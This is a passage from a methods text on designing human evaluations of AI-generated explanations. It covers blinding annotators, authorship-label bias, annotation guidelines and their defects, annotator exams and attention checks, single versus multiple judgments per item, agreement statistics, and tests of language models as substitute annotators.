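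Neutral labels can't hide a distinctive style. In the legal-terms study, an annotator could have learned to recognise the augmented system's badly formatted citations after a few items. The three scholars who compared models for Sencar and colleagues did not see the models' names, but they led the teams that had prepared the training answers. They may have recognised their teams' style in the output of the model trained on those answers.

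The designer can put all citations into one format and remove stock openings such as "Certainly!" from both systems' texts, without changing the content. Deleting the citations would better hide which system wrote each text, but annotators could no longer check the citations. If a distinctive feature, such as the use of court cases, is part of what makes one system better, the designer has to accept that annotators may recognise the system by it.

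A short test after the main task can show whether the blinding worked. The designer shows annotators one labelled explanation from each system, then asks which system wrote which explanation in 20 new pairs. Someone who is guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If many annotators do that well, the report should say that they could probably tell the systems apart.

### What annotators believe about authorship

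Annotators who believe a machine wrote a text may judge it more harshly. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 75 Czech lawyers and law students to score two acknowledgements of debt from 1 to 5. People had written both documents, which were about 200 and 250 words long. The researchers told each participant that one was "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted", and swapped the labels between two groups. The table shows the scores for correctness.

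| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Document labelled "human-crafted" | Longer, average 4.87 | Shorter, average 4.50 |
| Document labelled "AI-generated" | Shorter, average 4.00 | Longer, average 4.44 |
| "Human-crafted" document scored higher | 26 people | 9 people |
| "AI-generated" document scored higher | 0 people | 7 people |
| Equal scores | 13 people | 20 people |

Overall, 35 people gave the higher score to the document with the human label, and 7 gave it to the one with the AI label. The formulas for separating a system difference from an order effect also apply here. The human label added about 0.47 points, slightly more than the 0.41-point difference between the longer document and the shorter one.

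The order may explain part of the label's effect, because the survey asked both groups to score the "AI-generated" document first. Four groups, one for each combination of label and order, would have separated the two effects. The labels were also prominent, in colour at the top and bottom of each document, so an annotator's private suspicion about the source might have less influence.

If both explanations come from language models, the designer can safely tell annotators so, because the information applies equally to both. Telling them may still lower the share of explanations they call acceptable. If one explanation comes from a person, the designer can tell annotators that people or computer programs may have written the texts and that they won't be told which. If the designer says nothing, annotators are left to make their own assumptions, which may differ.

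The designer can also ask annotators afterwards which texts they thought a machine had written. The answers need careful interpretation, because people may attribute a text to a machine after deciding that they dislike it. If the goal is to predict how readers will react to explanations labelled as machine-written, the designer should show the real labels. The results will then reflect both the quality of the text and readers' attitudes to its source.

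## Writing the guidelines and training the annotators

A comparison sheet has room for a question and perhaps a one-line definition. The guidelines contain everything else annotators need to judge the last pair the same way as the first. They should also be available to anyone reading the finished study, because "annotators found system A more factual" means little unless readers know what counted as an error.

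Most researchers don't publish their guidelines. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched 3,233 papers from three leading language technology conferences from 2020 to 2022. Of the 677 papers that involved human evaluation, only 202 (29.84%) released their guidelines. The true share may be a little higher, because Ruan and colleagues counted only guidelines for judging generated text, while the 677 papers seem to include other kinds of evaluation. The 202 papers contained 227 guidelines, and four trained students found defects in 77.09% of them.

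### Eight kinds of defect

Ruan and colleagues sort the defects into seven named types and an eighth for everything else. The table shows each type with an invented instruction for the study of stale bread.

| Defect | Faulty instruction | Better instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Choose the more consistent explanation. | Choose the explanation that contradicts itself less. Ignore whether it agrees with the reference works. |
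| Unclear rating | Say which explanation is clearer. | Choose the explanation that an adult with no training in chemistry would understand more easily on first reading. |
| Edge cases | Choose the explanation that has no errors. | Choose the explanation with fewer errors. If they have the same number, answer "no preference". |
| Prior knowledge | Check the account of retrogradation. | Retrogradation is the return of softened starch to a crystalline form. Check the account of it against the first reference work. |
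| Unconscious bias | Say how much better the new system's explanation is. | Say which explanation is better, or that neither is. |
| Inflexible instructions | Score every sentence for clarity from 1 to 10 and add up the scores. | Read the whole explanation, then judge how easy it is to follow. |
| Ethical issues | These questions come from customers' emails to a bakery. | These questions come from customers' emails to a bakery. The customers agreed to this use, and we removed their names. |
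| Others | If both explanations are wrong, choose the | If both explanations are wrong, choose the one with fewer errors. |

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common defects. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) contains examples of ambiguous definitions. Twelve people ranked explanations of why a fact-checking system was unsure, often because its sources disagreed. The study defined one category, consistency, as containing "logically consistent statements to the input". An explanation that accurately reports two conflicting sources matches the input, but an annotator could also call it inconsistent. Another category, non-redundancy, covers both irrelevance and repetition, and its definition doesn't settle whether repetition is worse than irrelevant material. Agreement was moderate to low. Sun and colleagues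 attribute this to the task's complexity, but the definitions may have contributed.

A single word in the guidelines can bias annotators. Sencar and colleagues hid which model wrote each answer, but their instructions named the systems in the study and called one of them "Baseline", which suggests that the researchers expected it to lose.

Designers easily overlook flaws in their own writing. Even the instructions that Ruan and colleagues gave their students use two names for the same defect, which is "edge cases" in the list of definitions but "insufficient coverage" in the labelling steps.

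Some of the defects behind the 77.09% figure, such as failing to mention consent, are unlikely to change which text wins, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of the studies reached wrong conclusions. Ruan and colleagues report that agreement generally fell as the number of defects rose. In their example, Cohen's kappa reached 0.807 for a guideline with no defects and was between 0.50 and 0.64 for one with three. But the first guideline came from a paper on matching sentences between texts and the second from a paper on moral framing in political tweets, which people would probably disagree about more under any guideline.

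The researchers also had the now long-outdated GPT-3.5 write 239 guidelines. Over half had defects. Compared with the published guidelines, they left out hard cases less often but were more often too rigid. A designer can therefore ask a language model which cases a draft fails to cover, then decide how to handle those cases themselves.

### What the guidelines should contain

The guidelines should start with the description of the reader used on the comparison sheet. Each category then needs its question, a positive example and a negative example. Lv and colleagues list signs of good and bad quality for each of their categories. For usefulness, the good signs include facts and citations that a reader can verify, and the bad signs include padding and restating the question. Short sample texts would make such a list more precise, since two annotators may disagree about what counts as padding.

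Annotators also need to know how large a difference must be before they choose a winner, which sources to check, and how long to spend on them. The guidelines should also list anything that might sway annotators but that they should ignore. Lv and colleagues warn against rewarding length, formatting or the number of citations, and ask annotators to check whether each citation supports the claim beside it. Sencar and colleagues also warn against judging an answer by how closely it resembles what the annotator would have written, a warning that experts especially need.

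Finally, the guidelines need decisions on hard cases. Three that most studies of explanations will meet are pairs where both explanations are wrong, where one system refuses to explain, and where one explanation is much longer. A short guideline for factuality in the bread study could look like this:

> **Factuality: which explanation is more accurate?** The reader is an adult with no training in chemistry who wants to know where to keep bread. Compare both explanations with the two reference works linked on the sheet, and count a statement as false only if either work contradicts it. An error is serious if it would give the reader the wrong main cause or lead them to store bread badly. All other errors are minor. For example, it is true that starch in the loaf slowly returns to a crystalline form, which makes the bread hard. It is a serious error to say that bread hardens in the refrigerator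 mainly because the air there is dry, and a minor one to say that a refrigerator is usually at 10°C, which is too high. Choose the explanation with fewer serious errors. If they tie, choose the one with fewer minor errors, and if they tie again, answer "no preference". Count the errors, not the share of sentences that contain one, so choose two sentences with no errors over ten sentences with one minor error. Ignore style, length and whether the statements answer the question. If Explanation 1 consists only of a refusal, such as "I can't give advice about food", leave the question blank and write "Explanation 1 refuses" in the problems box, even if Explanation 2 has an error. Spend up to five minutes checking, starting with the main cause. If you run out of time, answer from what you have found and write "not fully checked" in the problems box.

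Another designer could reasonably decide these cases differently. If a refusal could win on factuality, a system that refused every request would have a perfect record, but if refusals always lost, the category would partly measure willingness to answer. Leaving the factuality question blank avoids both problems, as long as the report gives the number of refusals for each system. Counting errors favours short explanations, so a designer who wants detailed ones might prefer errors per sentence, but must choose the measure before seeing any results.

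The rule about statements that the sources don't cover works better for explanations about bread than for explanations about law. If a legal explanation cites a case that nobody can find, the system probably invented the case. Sencar and colleagues treat invented citations, quotations and statistics as critical errors that usually outweigh an answer's other strengths.

### Three published guidelines

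Lv and colleagues published an unusually detailed guideline for comparing long research reports. Annotators first note what the query asks for. They read each report in full without comparing the two, then reread them side by side. They then make a forced choice and write one to three sentences giving the main reason. The researchers expect this to take 10 to 15 minutes on average and flag any pair finished in under three minutes. Flagging fast responses catches annotators who skim, but not those who leave the page open while doing something else. An auditor can also check the written reasons.

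The guideline is less convincing on conflicts between categories. Lv and colleagues say they set no fixed weights because they wanted to capture how people trade off different qualities. But they ask annotators to follow a set order of priority when categories favor different explanations. Trade-offs arise only in these conflicts, so the judgments that should show the annotators' priorities may instead reflect the researchers'.

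In PARIKSHA, the study of chatbots in Indian languages, Watts and colleagues gave annotators three options: the first response is best, the second is best, or both are equal. They told annotators to choose "both are equal" only if they couldn't analyse the responses or if both were garbage, and to pick the better one if both were good. A count of "both are equal" answers therefore mixes pairs that the annotator couldn't judge with pairs where both systems failed. It may also include pairs of equal quality, if some annotators took the label literally. The bread sheet separates these cases by asking whether each explanation is acceptable and providing a box for problems.

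Watts and colleagues handled one hard case well by telling annotators to prefer a response that is only 30–40% relevant, or has repetition or small spelling mistakes, over one that is garbage. They also asked for a spoken reason of 20 to 35 seconds. This suits people working on smartphones, but with three annotators judging each of 21,690 pairs, the recordings would total about 360 to 630 hours.

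When annotators rated single responses, they scored language and task quality from 0 to 2, where higher was better. They scored hallucination 0 if nothing in the response was false and 1 if something was, so higher was worse. People who work quickly can easily confuse scales that run in opposite directions. A comparison sheet that asks "Which is clearer?" and then "Which has more errors?" has the same problem.

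Sencar and colleagues separated "Tie", for two good answers, from "Both Fail", for two unsuitable ones, but they defined failure only in general terms and gave no worked examples. In one comparison, one of their three scholars chose "Both Fail" in 32.0% of judgments, while the other two chose it in 6.0% and 5.3%. With two or three worked examples, the scholars might have noticed that their thresholds differed.

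### Imposing a standard or inviting personal judgment

Guidelines can ask annotators to apply the designer's standard or their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement among annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, varied greatly with the instructions.

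| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement. Annotators who received it also tended to disagree about the same posts as annotators giving personal opinions, so they probably fell back on their own views. Designers who define each category in one line may be collecting personal judgments without realising it. But the experiment used yes-or-no decisions about hate speech, and detailed guidelines may help less when people compare explanations.

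Detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement. The three scholars in Sencar and colleagues' study had helped to develop the standard they applied, yet their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.142. All three still preferred the model trained on the experts' answers to the one trained without those answers, so people can disagree about many individual pairs but agree about which system is better overall.

When annotators follow an imposed standard, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the designer can look for the cause. When annotators use their own judgment, disagreement may be a real difference of opinion, and Röttger and colleagues point out that an agreement coefficient then can't measure data quality. Representing a population's personal judgments also requires many more annotators. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected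 opinions from 641 people but covered only 15 texts.

A study of explanations can impose a standard for some categories and rely on annotators' own judgment for others. Factuality needs an imposed standard, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the annotator's opinion. It is better to let ordinary readers judge whether a text is clear to them, since they have to understand it. The guidelines should state which approach applies to each category.

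### Pilots and calibration meetings

A pilot reveals hard cases that the designer didn't foresee. Several annotators independently judge the same pairs using the draft guidelines, and the designer studies the pairs they disagreed on. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* proposes that annotators record which rule they applied to each item, because the link between a guideline and a label is otherwise lost. If annotators disagree on 15 of 50 pilot pairs, and in nine of those they cite the rule about serious and minor errors, the designer knows which rule to rewrite.

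In a calibration meeting, annotators discuss such disagreements. They should judge the pairs alone beforehand, or the first person to speak may decide everyone's answer. The designer then adds each decision to the guidelines so that annotators who join later and researchers who repeat the study can apply it. Annotators test the revised guidelines on new pairs, because on the old ones they could remember what the group decided.

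The main study should exclude pilot pairs, and the guidelines should not change once it begins. If a new hard case forces a change, annotators need to revisit the earlier pairs that the change affects.

### Exams and attention checks

Before the main study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, candidates took a paid exam of three tasks in which they judged single explanations. The researchers graded the exam against their own answers, and the 17 candidates in the first run scored between 5 and 14 out of 18. The researchers then read the answers and decided case by case whom to admit. Admitting everyone who scored at least 11, the median, would have given nearly the same result, so they made 11 the pass mark for later runs.

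Wiegreffe and colleagues set a pass mark of 61% on their exam for annotators. This is less lenient than it looks, because the best candidate matched the researchers on only 78% of the questions, and an 80% pass mark would have rejected everyone. They describe some of their questions as ambiguous, so a designer who sees similarly low scores should check the exam before blaming the candidates.

Lv and colleagues required candidates to agree with the researchers on 80% of 20 practice pairs, followed by a discussion with the lead annotator. An exam that short is imprecise. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 80% of all such pairs has only a 63% chance of getting 16 or more right, compared with 24% for someone who would agree on 70%. A longer exam or a second attempt would reduce the number of good candidates who fail by chance.

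Attention checks test whether people are still reading once the study has started. One kind is a pair in which one explanation answers a different question, so any careful reader would find it less relevant. The check should look like every other pair. Ruan and colleagues reproduce a guideline that warned annotators about texts containing random words and specified the score to give them. A check announced this way mainly tests whether people read the instructions.

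Failing one check is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careful annotators fail 5% of checks. With four checks, 19% of them will fail at least one. Allowing one failure excludes only 1.4% of careful annotators, but it passes 31% of people who pick a side at random. With eight checks and one failure allowed, the study excludes 5.7% of careful annotators and passes only 3.5% of those who pick at random.

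Lv and colleagues used pairs with known answers as checks for 5% of each batch, and paused annotators whose accuracy on them fell below 80% "across a sliding window of 50 items". If that means 50 pairs of any kind, the window contains two or three checks, and a single mistake would pause someone. If it means 50 checks, the window covers 1,000 pairs, roughly as many as the average annotator judged in the project. The checks also came from the practice pairs, so annotators could pass by remembering the answers.

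### When training teaches the designer's taste

Training can raise agreement because annotators understand the rules better, or because they have learned what the designer likes. Lv and colleagues say their practice round was not meant to enforce a single correct taste, but candidates had to match the researchers' overall preferences, which the researchers themselves had agreed on only after long discussion. A candidate who understood every rule could therefore still fail by weighing the categories differently.

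Wiegreffe and colleagues let annotators decide what "relevant" meant because they held that an explanation is good only if people find it satisfying. Yet their exam for selecting annotators used the same form and compared candidates' answers with the researchers' own. They also replaced the work of any annotator whose removal substantially raised Krippendorff's alpha. This can remove careless annotators, but it also removes careful ones with unusual opinions and makes the rest appear to agree more than a new group would.

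The students in the survey of guidelines had a high kappa of 0.722, but they too may have agreed partly because they had all learned to label as the researchers did. To take part, they had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of a test, and the researchers made them redo a day's work if its accuracy fell below 80%.

An exam is safer if every answer follows from a written rule or a source that candidates can check. The designer and a colleague should answer the questions separately, without knowing which system wrote each explanation, and drop any question they answer differently. For categories that depend on personal judgment, the exam should test only whether candidates read carefully.

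The designer can also measure the effect of training by giving a sample of pairs to people who have seen only the question and the description of the reader. Suppose trained annotators find system A clearer in 70% of 100 pairs, while untrained readers do in 50%. If the explanations are for the general public, the untrained readers' answer is the better guide to clarity, even if the trained annotators agree closely with one another. On factuality, a similar gap could simply mean that the trained annotators had checked the sources.

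## Assigning one annotator or several

A designer who can pay for 84 judgments could have one annotator judge each of 84 items, or two annotators judge each of 42. The first option covers more items, but the second lets the designer measure how often annotators agree.

### More items or more judgments per item

Leave ties aside, and score each judgment 1 if the annotator prefers system A and 0 if they prefer system B. The average score is A's share. A repeat of the study would give a slightly different share, for two reasons. System A does better on some items than on others, so the result depends on which items the designer happens to draw (item variance). People also answer differently about the same item, so it depends on who judges it (judgment noise). With N items, K annotators for each and a budget of B = N × K judgments,

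variance of A's share = item variance / N + judgment noise / (N × K)

= (K × item variance + judgment noise) / B.

With a fixed budget, raising K only increases the numerator. One judgment per item is therefore best when new items are free, however noisy the judgments are. The table uses an item variance of 0.10 and judgment noise of 0.15.

| Design | Calculation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
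| 84 items judged once | (0.10 + 0.15) / 84 | 0.0030 | 5.5 points |
| 42 items judged twice | (0.20 + 0.15) / 84 | 0.0042 | 6.5 points |
| 42 items judged once | (0.10 + 0.15) / 42 | 0.0060 | 7.7 points |

Judging 42 items twice is as informative as judging 60 items once, so a second judgment of an item adds about 43% as much information as a judgment of a new item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured a similar drop in three datasets where several people had labelled the emotion in each item. The second label revealed for an item improved predictions of the panel's labels only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

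*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes the same choice in a competition for systems that answer questions with citations. The organisers did not have the resources to check every cited passage, so they checked only the first one in each sentence and covered more topics.

New items are not always available, though. If only 42 exist, a second judgment of each lowers the variance from 0.0060 to 0.0042, and a third lowers it to 0.0036. Adding more annotators cannot bring it below 0.10 / 42, or 0.0024, because the items are a small sample.

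New items may also be expensive. If preparing an item has a cost of its own, the best number of annotators per item is roughly

K = √[(cost of preparing an item / cost of a judgment) × (judgment noise / item variance)].

Suppose a lawyer needs 30 minutes to find a suitable legal term and gather the material for both systems, and an annotator needs 10 minutes to compare the explanations. The formula gives √(3 × 1.5), or about 2.1, so two annotators per item would be the best use of the money.

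A further limit comes from leanings that an annotator brings to every item, such as a taste for short explanations. These don't average out over items. They add a term to the variance, equal to the variance of people's leanings divided by the number of people. Suppose leanings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that they account for 0.01 of the 0.15 in judgment noise. If two annotators share 84 items, the variance is

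0.24 / 84 + 0.01 / 2 = 0.0079,

and nearly two-thirds of it comes from having only two people. Doubling the number of items would reduce it only to 0.0064. Giving the original 84 items to twelve people, seven each, would reduce it to 0.0037 without a single extra judgment. So single judgments work best when many people share the items, provided the designer can find and train that many.

### A test with professional translators

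Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used real data to compare collecting more items with collecting more judgments per item. They used 181 English documents, with German translations from 15 sources and Chinese translations from 13. One source in each language was a human translator and the rest were machine translation systems. For each document, three professional translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, marked the errors in every translation. Each error lowered the translation's score by an amount that depended on the error's type and severity. The data contain nearly 140,000 scored segments, most one sentence long.

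The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing only some of these scores. They measured how often two studies with the same design would reach the same conclusions, and called the share of matching pairs the stable ranking probability. Suppose one study finds system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A second study matches it only if it also ranks A above B and C above D, whether or not those differences are significant.

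For the same total number of scores, studies in which one translator scored each document were consistently more stable, in both languages, than studies in which two translators scored each of half as many documents. The researchers drew new documents for each simulated study in this test. If they had reused the same documents, two double-scored studies would often have contained the same scores, because each document had only three to choose from, and would have looked more stable than they were.

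A larger gain came from having the same person score every system's translation of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without that rule. When a study compares two systems side by side, the same annotator automatically judges both outputs. With three systems, each item produces three pairs, and the designer should give all three to one annotator. Otherwise, someone who likes brevity might compare A with B while someone who likes detail compares B with C, and the ranking would mix their preferences.

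Dividing the work equally gave more stable results for German, but dividing it very unequally gave more stable results for Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern in the Chinese data. Pairs of Chinese translators agreed less than pairs of German translators on the ranking of systems for a single document (a rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40), but more on the ranking over all the documents the pair had in common (0.85 against 0.69). It therefore mattered little which Chinese translator did most of the work, as long as that person saw many documents. The researchers still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce differences between annotators.

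Riley and colleagues warn that their annotators were experts who knew the task well, so the advice may not apply to non-experts. Noise alone would not change the advice, since single judgments are better under the formula even when noise is high. But some crowdworkers click without reading, and a designer who never gives two people the same item has fewer ways to notice. A stable ranking may also be inaccurate, since a study could repeatedly produce the same wrong one.

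Single judgments are also unsuitable when the result for each item matters, such as when a publisher wants to print the better of two explanations of every term. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing the better one, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Riley and colleagues mention a 2015 study of crowdworkers that needed at least 15 ratings per translation to get close to reference scores. A designer who only wants to know which system is better overall doesn't need that precision on every item.

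### What single assignment hides

When only one person judges each item, as in the legal-terms study, the designer can't calculate an agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell whether a second scholar would have given the same answers.

Personal taste is also hard to detect. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) had three annotators rank three explanations of the verdict on each of 40 political claims. Professional fact-checkers wrote one explanation, and two systems produced the others by selecting sentences from the fact-checkers' full report. The table gives each annotator's average ranks for non-contradiction, meaning that an explanation doesn't contradict the claim or the fact check. Lower ranks are better, and ties were allowed.

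| | Fact-checkers | System trained only to explain | System trained to explain and give verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Second annotator | 2.18 | 1.63 | 1.92 |
| Third annotator | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.18 |

A study that relied only on the first annotator would have found that the professionals contradicted themselves least, while one that relied only on the second would have found the opposite.

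Random assignment can reveal some differences between annotators even without shared items. Suppose two annotators receive 21 items each, drawn at random from 42. One prefers system A on 17 and the other on 9. If they had the same standards, a gap that large would arise only about one time in 40, so they probably judge differently. If the annotators had picked their own items, the gap could arise because one chose more tax law and the other more criminal law, and system A explains tax law better.

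Individual mistakes are even harder to find. If an annotator confuses Explanation 1 with Explanation 2 on one sheet, the answer looks like any other, and researchers would have no reason to doubt it without another judgment of the same item.

### A double-judged subset

The designer can estimate agreement and keep most of the precision of single judgments by having a second person judge only some of the items. For example, with 130 judgments and the variances above, judging 130 items once each would give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Judging 100 items, 30 of them twice, would give a standard error of 4.8 points.

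The designer should draw the 30 items at random before the study starts and spread them throughout it. Annotators shouldn't know which items they are, or they may take more care over them. With four annotators, each of the six possible pairs of people can share five items. In the German half of their data, Riley and colleagues rotated translators so that each one shared documents with four of the other six. The Chinese translators worked in two teams of three that had no documents in common, so nobody could directly compare members of one team with members of the other.

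Suppose two annotators judge the same 30 items, with "no preference" allowed:

| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: no preference | Second annotator: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: A** | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| **First annotator: no preference** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **First annotator: B** | 1 | 1 | 4 |

They give the same answer on 12 + 4 + 4 = 20 items, or 67%. Each chooses A on 16 items, no preference on 8 and B on 6, so by chance alone they would agree on

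(16/30)² + (8/30)² + (6/30)² = 0.40, or 40%.

Cohen's kappa is (0.67 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.45, which many readers would consider mediocre. But the two annotators chose opposite winners in only two of the ten mismatches. In the other eight, one chose a winner and the other had no preference.

Ordinary kappa treats opposite choices the same as mismatches where only one annotator answers "no preference". If all ten mismatches had been opposite choices, five in each direction, the annotators would disagree about the winner on a third of the items, but agreement would still be 67% and kappa would be 0.42, almost the same as for the table. A weighted kappa that gives half credit when only one annotator answers "no preference" is 0.51 for the table and 0.27 for the ten opposite choices. The simplest solution is to print the table, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it.

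The table can also show differences in personal taste. The first annotator's answer was more favourable to A in five of the ten mismatches, and the second annotator's was in the other five, so neither leans towards A more than the other. A split of nine to one or more uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time and would suggest that the annotators have different standards.

Thirty items give only a rough estimate of kappa, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.7. That is enough to detect a category on which people hardly agree, but not to show that agreement is slightly better in one category than in another.

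A pilot with double judgments can also supply the numbers for the formula. When annotators must choose a winner, kappa estimates the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. If A wins about half the judgments, the total variance is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.40 means an item variance of 0.10 and judgment noise of 0.15.

### Typical agreement on explanations

Published agreement figures for explanations are mostly low, and they vary by category. In *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020) had five annotators compare pairs of explanations of why a statement defies common sense, such as "He eats his chips with toothpaste". The annotators could choose either explanation or declare a tie. The table shows their agreement and that of the three annotators who ranked explanations of fact checks. The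 studies use different agreement coefficients, so only figures from the same study can be compared.

| Study | Category | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues (Fleiss' kappa) | Informativeness | 0.43 |
| | Reasonability | 0.43 |
| | Fluency | 0.25 |
| Atanasova and colleagues (Krippendorff's alpha) | Overall quality | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 0.26 |
| | Non-redundancy | 0.18 |
| | Non-contradiction | −0.10 |

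Low agreement on fluency may be due more to the explanations than to the annotators. Ji and colleagues point out that GPT-2, the strongest of the systems they compared with their own, already wrote fluently, and 70% of the fluency judgments comparing the two were ties. When one answer is that common, people often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. If two annotators agree on 76% of pairs, kappa is 0.64 when all three answers are equally common, but 0.29 when both annotators answer "no preference" 80% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two answers.

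The negative alpha for non-contradiction means that the annotators agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Atanasova and colleagues note the lack of agreement on this category. They suggest that small shifts in rank and a tendency to declare ties lowered alpha in general, and that the task may be too hard for people.

An agreement coefficient can also fail to measure whether annotators agreed about the same item. Sun and colleagues had twelve people rank explanations of a fact-checking system's uncertainty. They report Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, for five categories in each of four sets of claims. Two of the twenty values were above 0.4, for consistency and coverage, and the other eighteen were below 0.16. But about three people ranked the explanations for each claim, and three unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.33 on average. The researchers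 therefore probably pooled rankings of different claims, in which case W measures how consistently the same system won.

Training can greatly improve agreement between annotators. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, first asked crowdworkers to score explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. All the workers had long records and approval rates of at least 98%, yet alpha was only 0.139. The researchers then hired graduate students, trained them and made them pass a test, and alpha rose to 0.721. However, both groups rated single explanations rather than comparing pairs.

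Agreement also depends on which systems are in the study. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long answers to scientific questions, with two experts for each comparison. The two agreed on 55.0% of pairs, but agreement was much higher when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality. Researchers should therefore expect lower agreement when comparing two similar systems than when comparing a good system with a bad one, even with the same annotators and guidelines.

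Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% when they give half credit to pairs where only one expert declares a tie. That can't be right, because half credit for every mismatch would raise agreement to only 77.5%. They could have reached 82.9% by giving those pairs full credit or leaving them out. The experts would then have chosen opposite winners on about 17% or 11% of all pairs, respectively, so most mismatches would have involved a tie in either case.

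The experts also weighed criteria differently. One's overall preferences most closely followed their own judgments of relevance and completeness, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims.

### Authors as annotators

Researchers often judge explanations themselves, as in the legal-terms study, because they know the subject, understand the categories and cost nothing extra. But they also know which result they hope for, which could bias their judgments.

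High agreement between two authors doesn't rule out bias. If both favour the new system, they will agree more often, so the agreement coefficient will rise as the result becomes more biased. Adding a third author who also favours the system doesn't help. Authors have usually also spent months discussing what "relevant" or "clear" means, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well anyone else could apply the guidelines.

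When an author is the first annotator, an outside annotator can judge a subset of the same items to check whether the author favours the new system. If the author's answer is more favourable to the new system in nine of ten disagreements, the designer should not rely on the author's judgments of the remaining items. If the disagreements split evenly, the report can say so, but ten disagreements are too few to reveal anything but a strong bias.

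When outside experts are scarce, authors should do the work where their bias matters least. They can write the guidelines, judge the pilot pairs, and check citations against a written rule. Outsiders should make the comparisons that depend on taste, such as which explanation is clearer. If authors must also make these comparisons, they should report their own results separately.

### Language models as second annotators

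A language model can cheaply judge every item in a study. In 2023, Huang and colleagues paid $2 for a model to rate 300 explanations three times each, and $450 for ratings by students. The model's three runs agreed with an alpha of 0.743, slightly higher than the students' alpha. But running one model three times is like asking one person three times, so the agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

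Before using a model in place of a second person, the designer needs to know whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a way to check this. The researcher sets aside one human annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. The researcher then uses a statistical test, which makes some allowance for the model's lower cost, to decide whether the model beat that person. This is repeated for each annotator, and if the model beat at least half of them, the result supports using it.

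A model can pass easily when people disagree a lot. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), three people labelled 58 items from an analysis of a language model's internal workings. Their average kappa with each other was 0.29, while a model's average kappa with them was 0.44, and the model beat all three. This can happen when each person's answers are noisy and the model's are close to what people would say on average. Such a result doesn't show the model is right, because its labels and the people's may all reflect the same superficial feature.

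The test requires the same people to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three or more human judgments each, replaces one judgment per item with the model's, and recalculates agreement. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so the model can pass if alpha falls no lower than about 0.34.

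Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35.3%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though picking the best of five gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Success depended mainly on the task, so a designer can't assume that a model that passed on one kind of text will pass on explanations.

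The test often needs about 100 items with at least three human judgments each. That makes at least about 300 judgments, several times the 84 pairs in the legal-terms study. The test makes sense for a project that will go on to collect thousands of judgments, but a small study could use the same effort to have people judge all its items.

When researchers don't run a formal test, they often compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. They must measure both the same way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' alpha was 0.08 higher on average when the researchers compared them with the majority vote of three people instead of with each person separately. A model could therefore seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other just because the researcher compared it with the majority.

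In the study of scientific answers, a model agreed with experts' overall preferences on 51.6% of pairs, close to the experts' own 55.0%. But it consistently scored one system, Elicit, higher than the experts did. Without Elicit, the correlation between the model's and the experts' rankings of systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format, which may have made Elicit's less appealing to people. Judging more items won't remove this kind of error, because it favours the same system across items. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

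Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences or events relate to each other. When the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, the 32 models supplied only about two independent votes. The formula for averaging *m* models is

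remaining variance = shared part + (total − shared part) / m,

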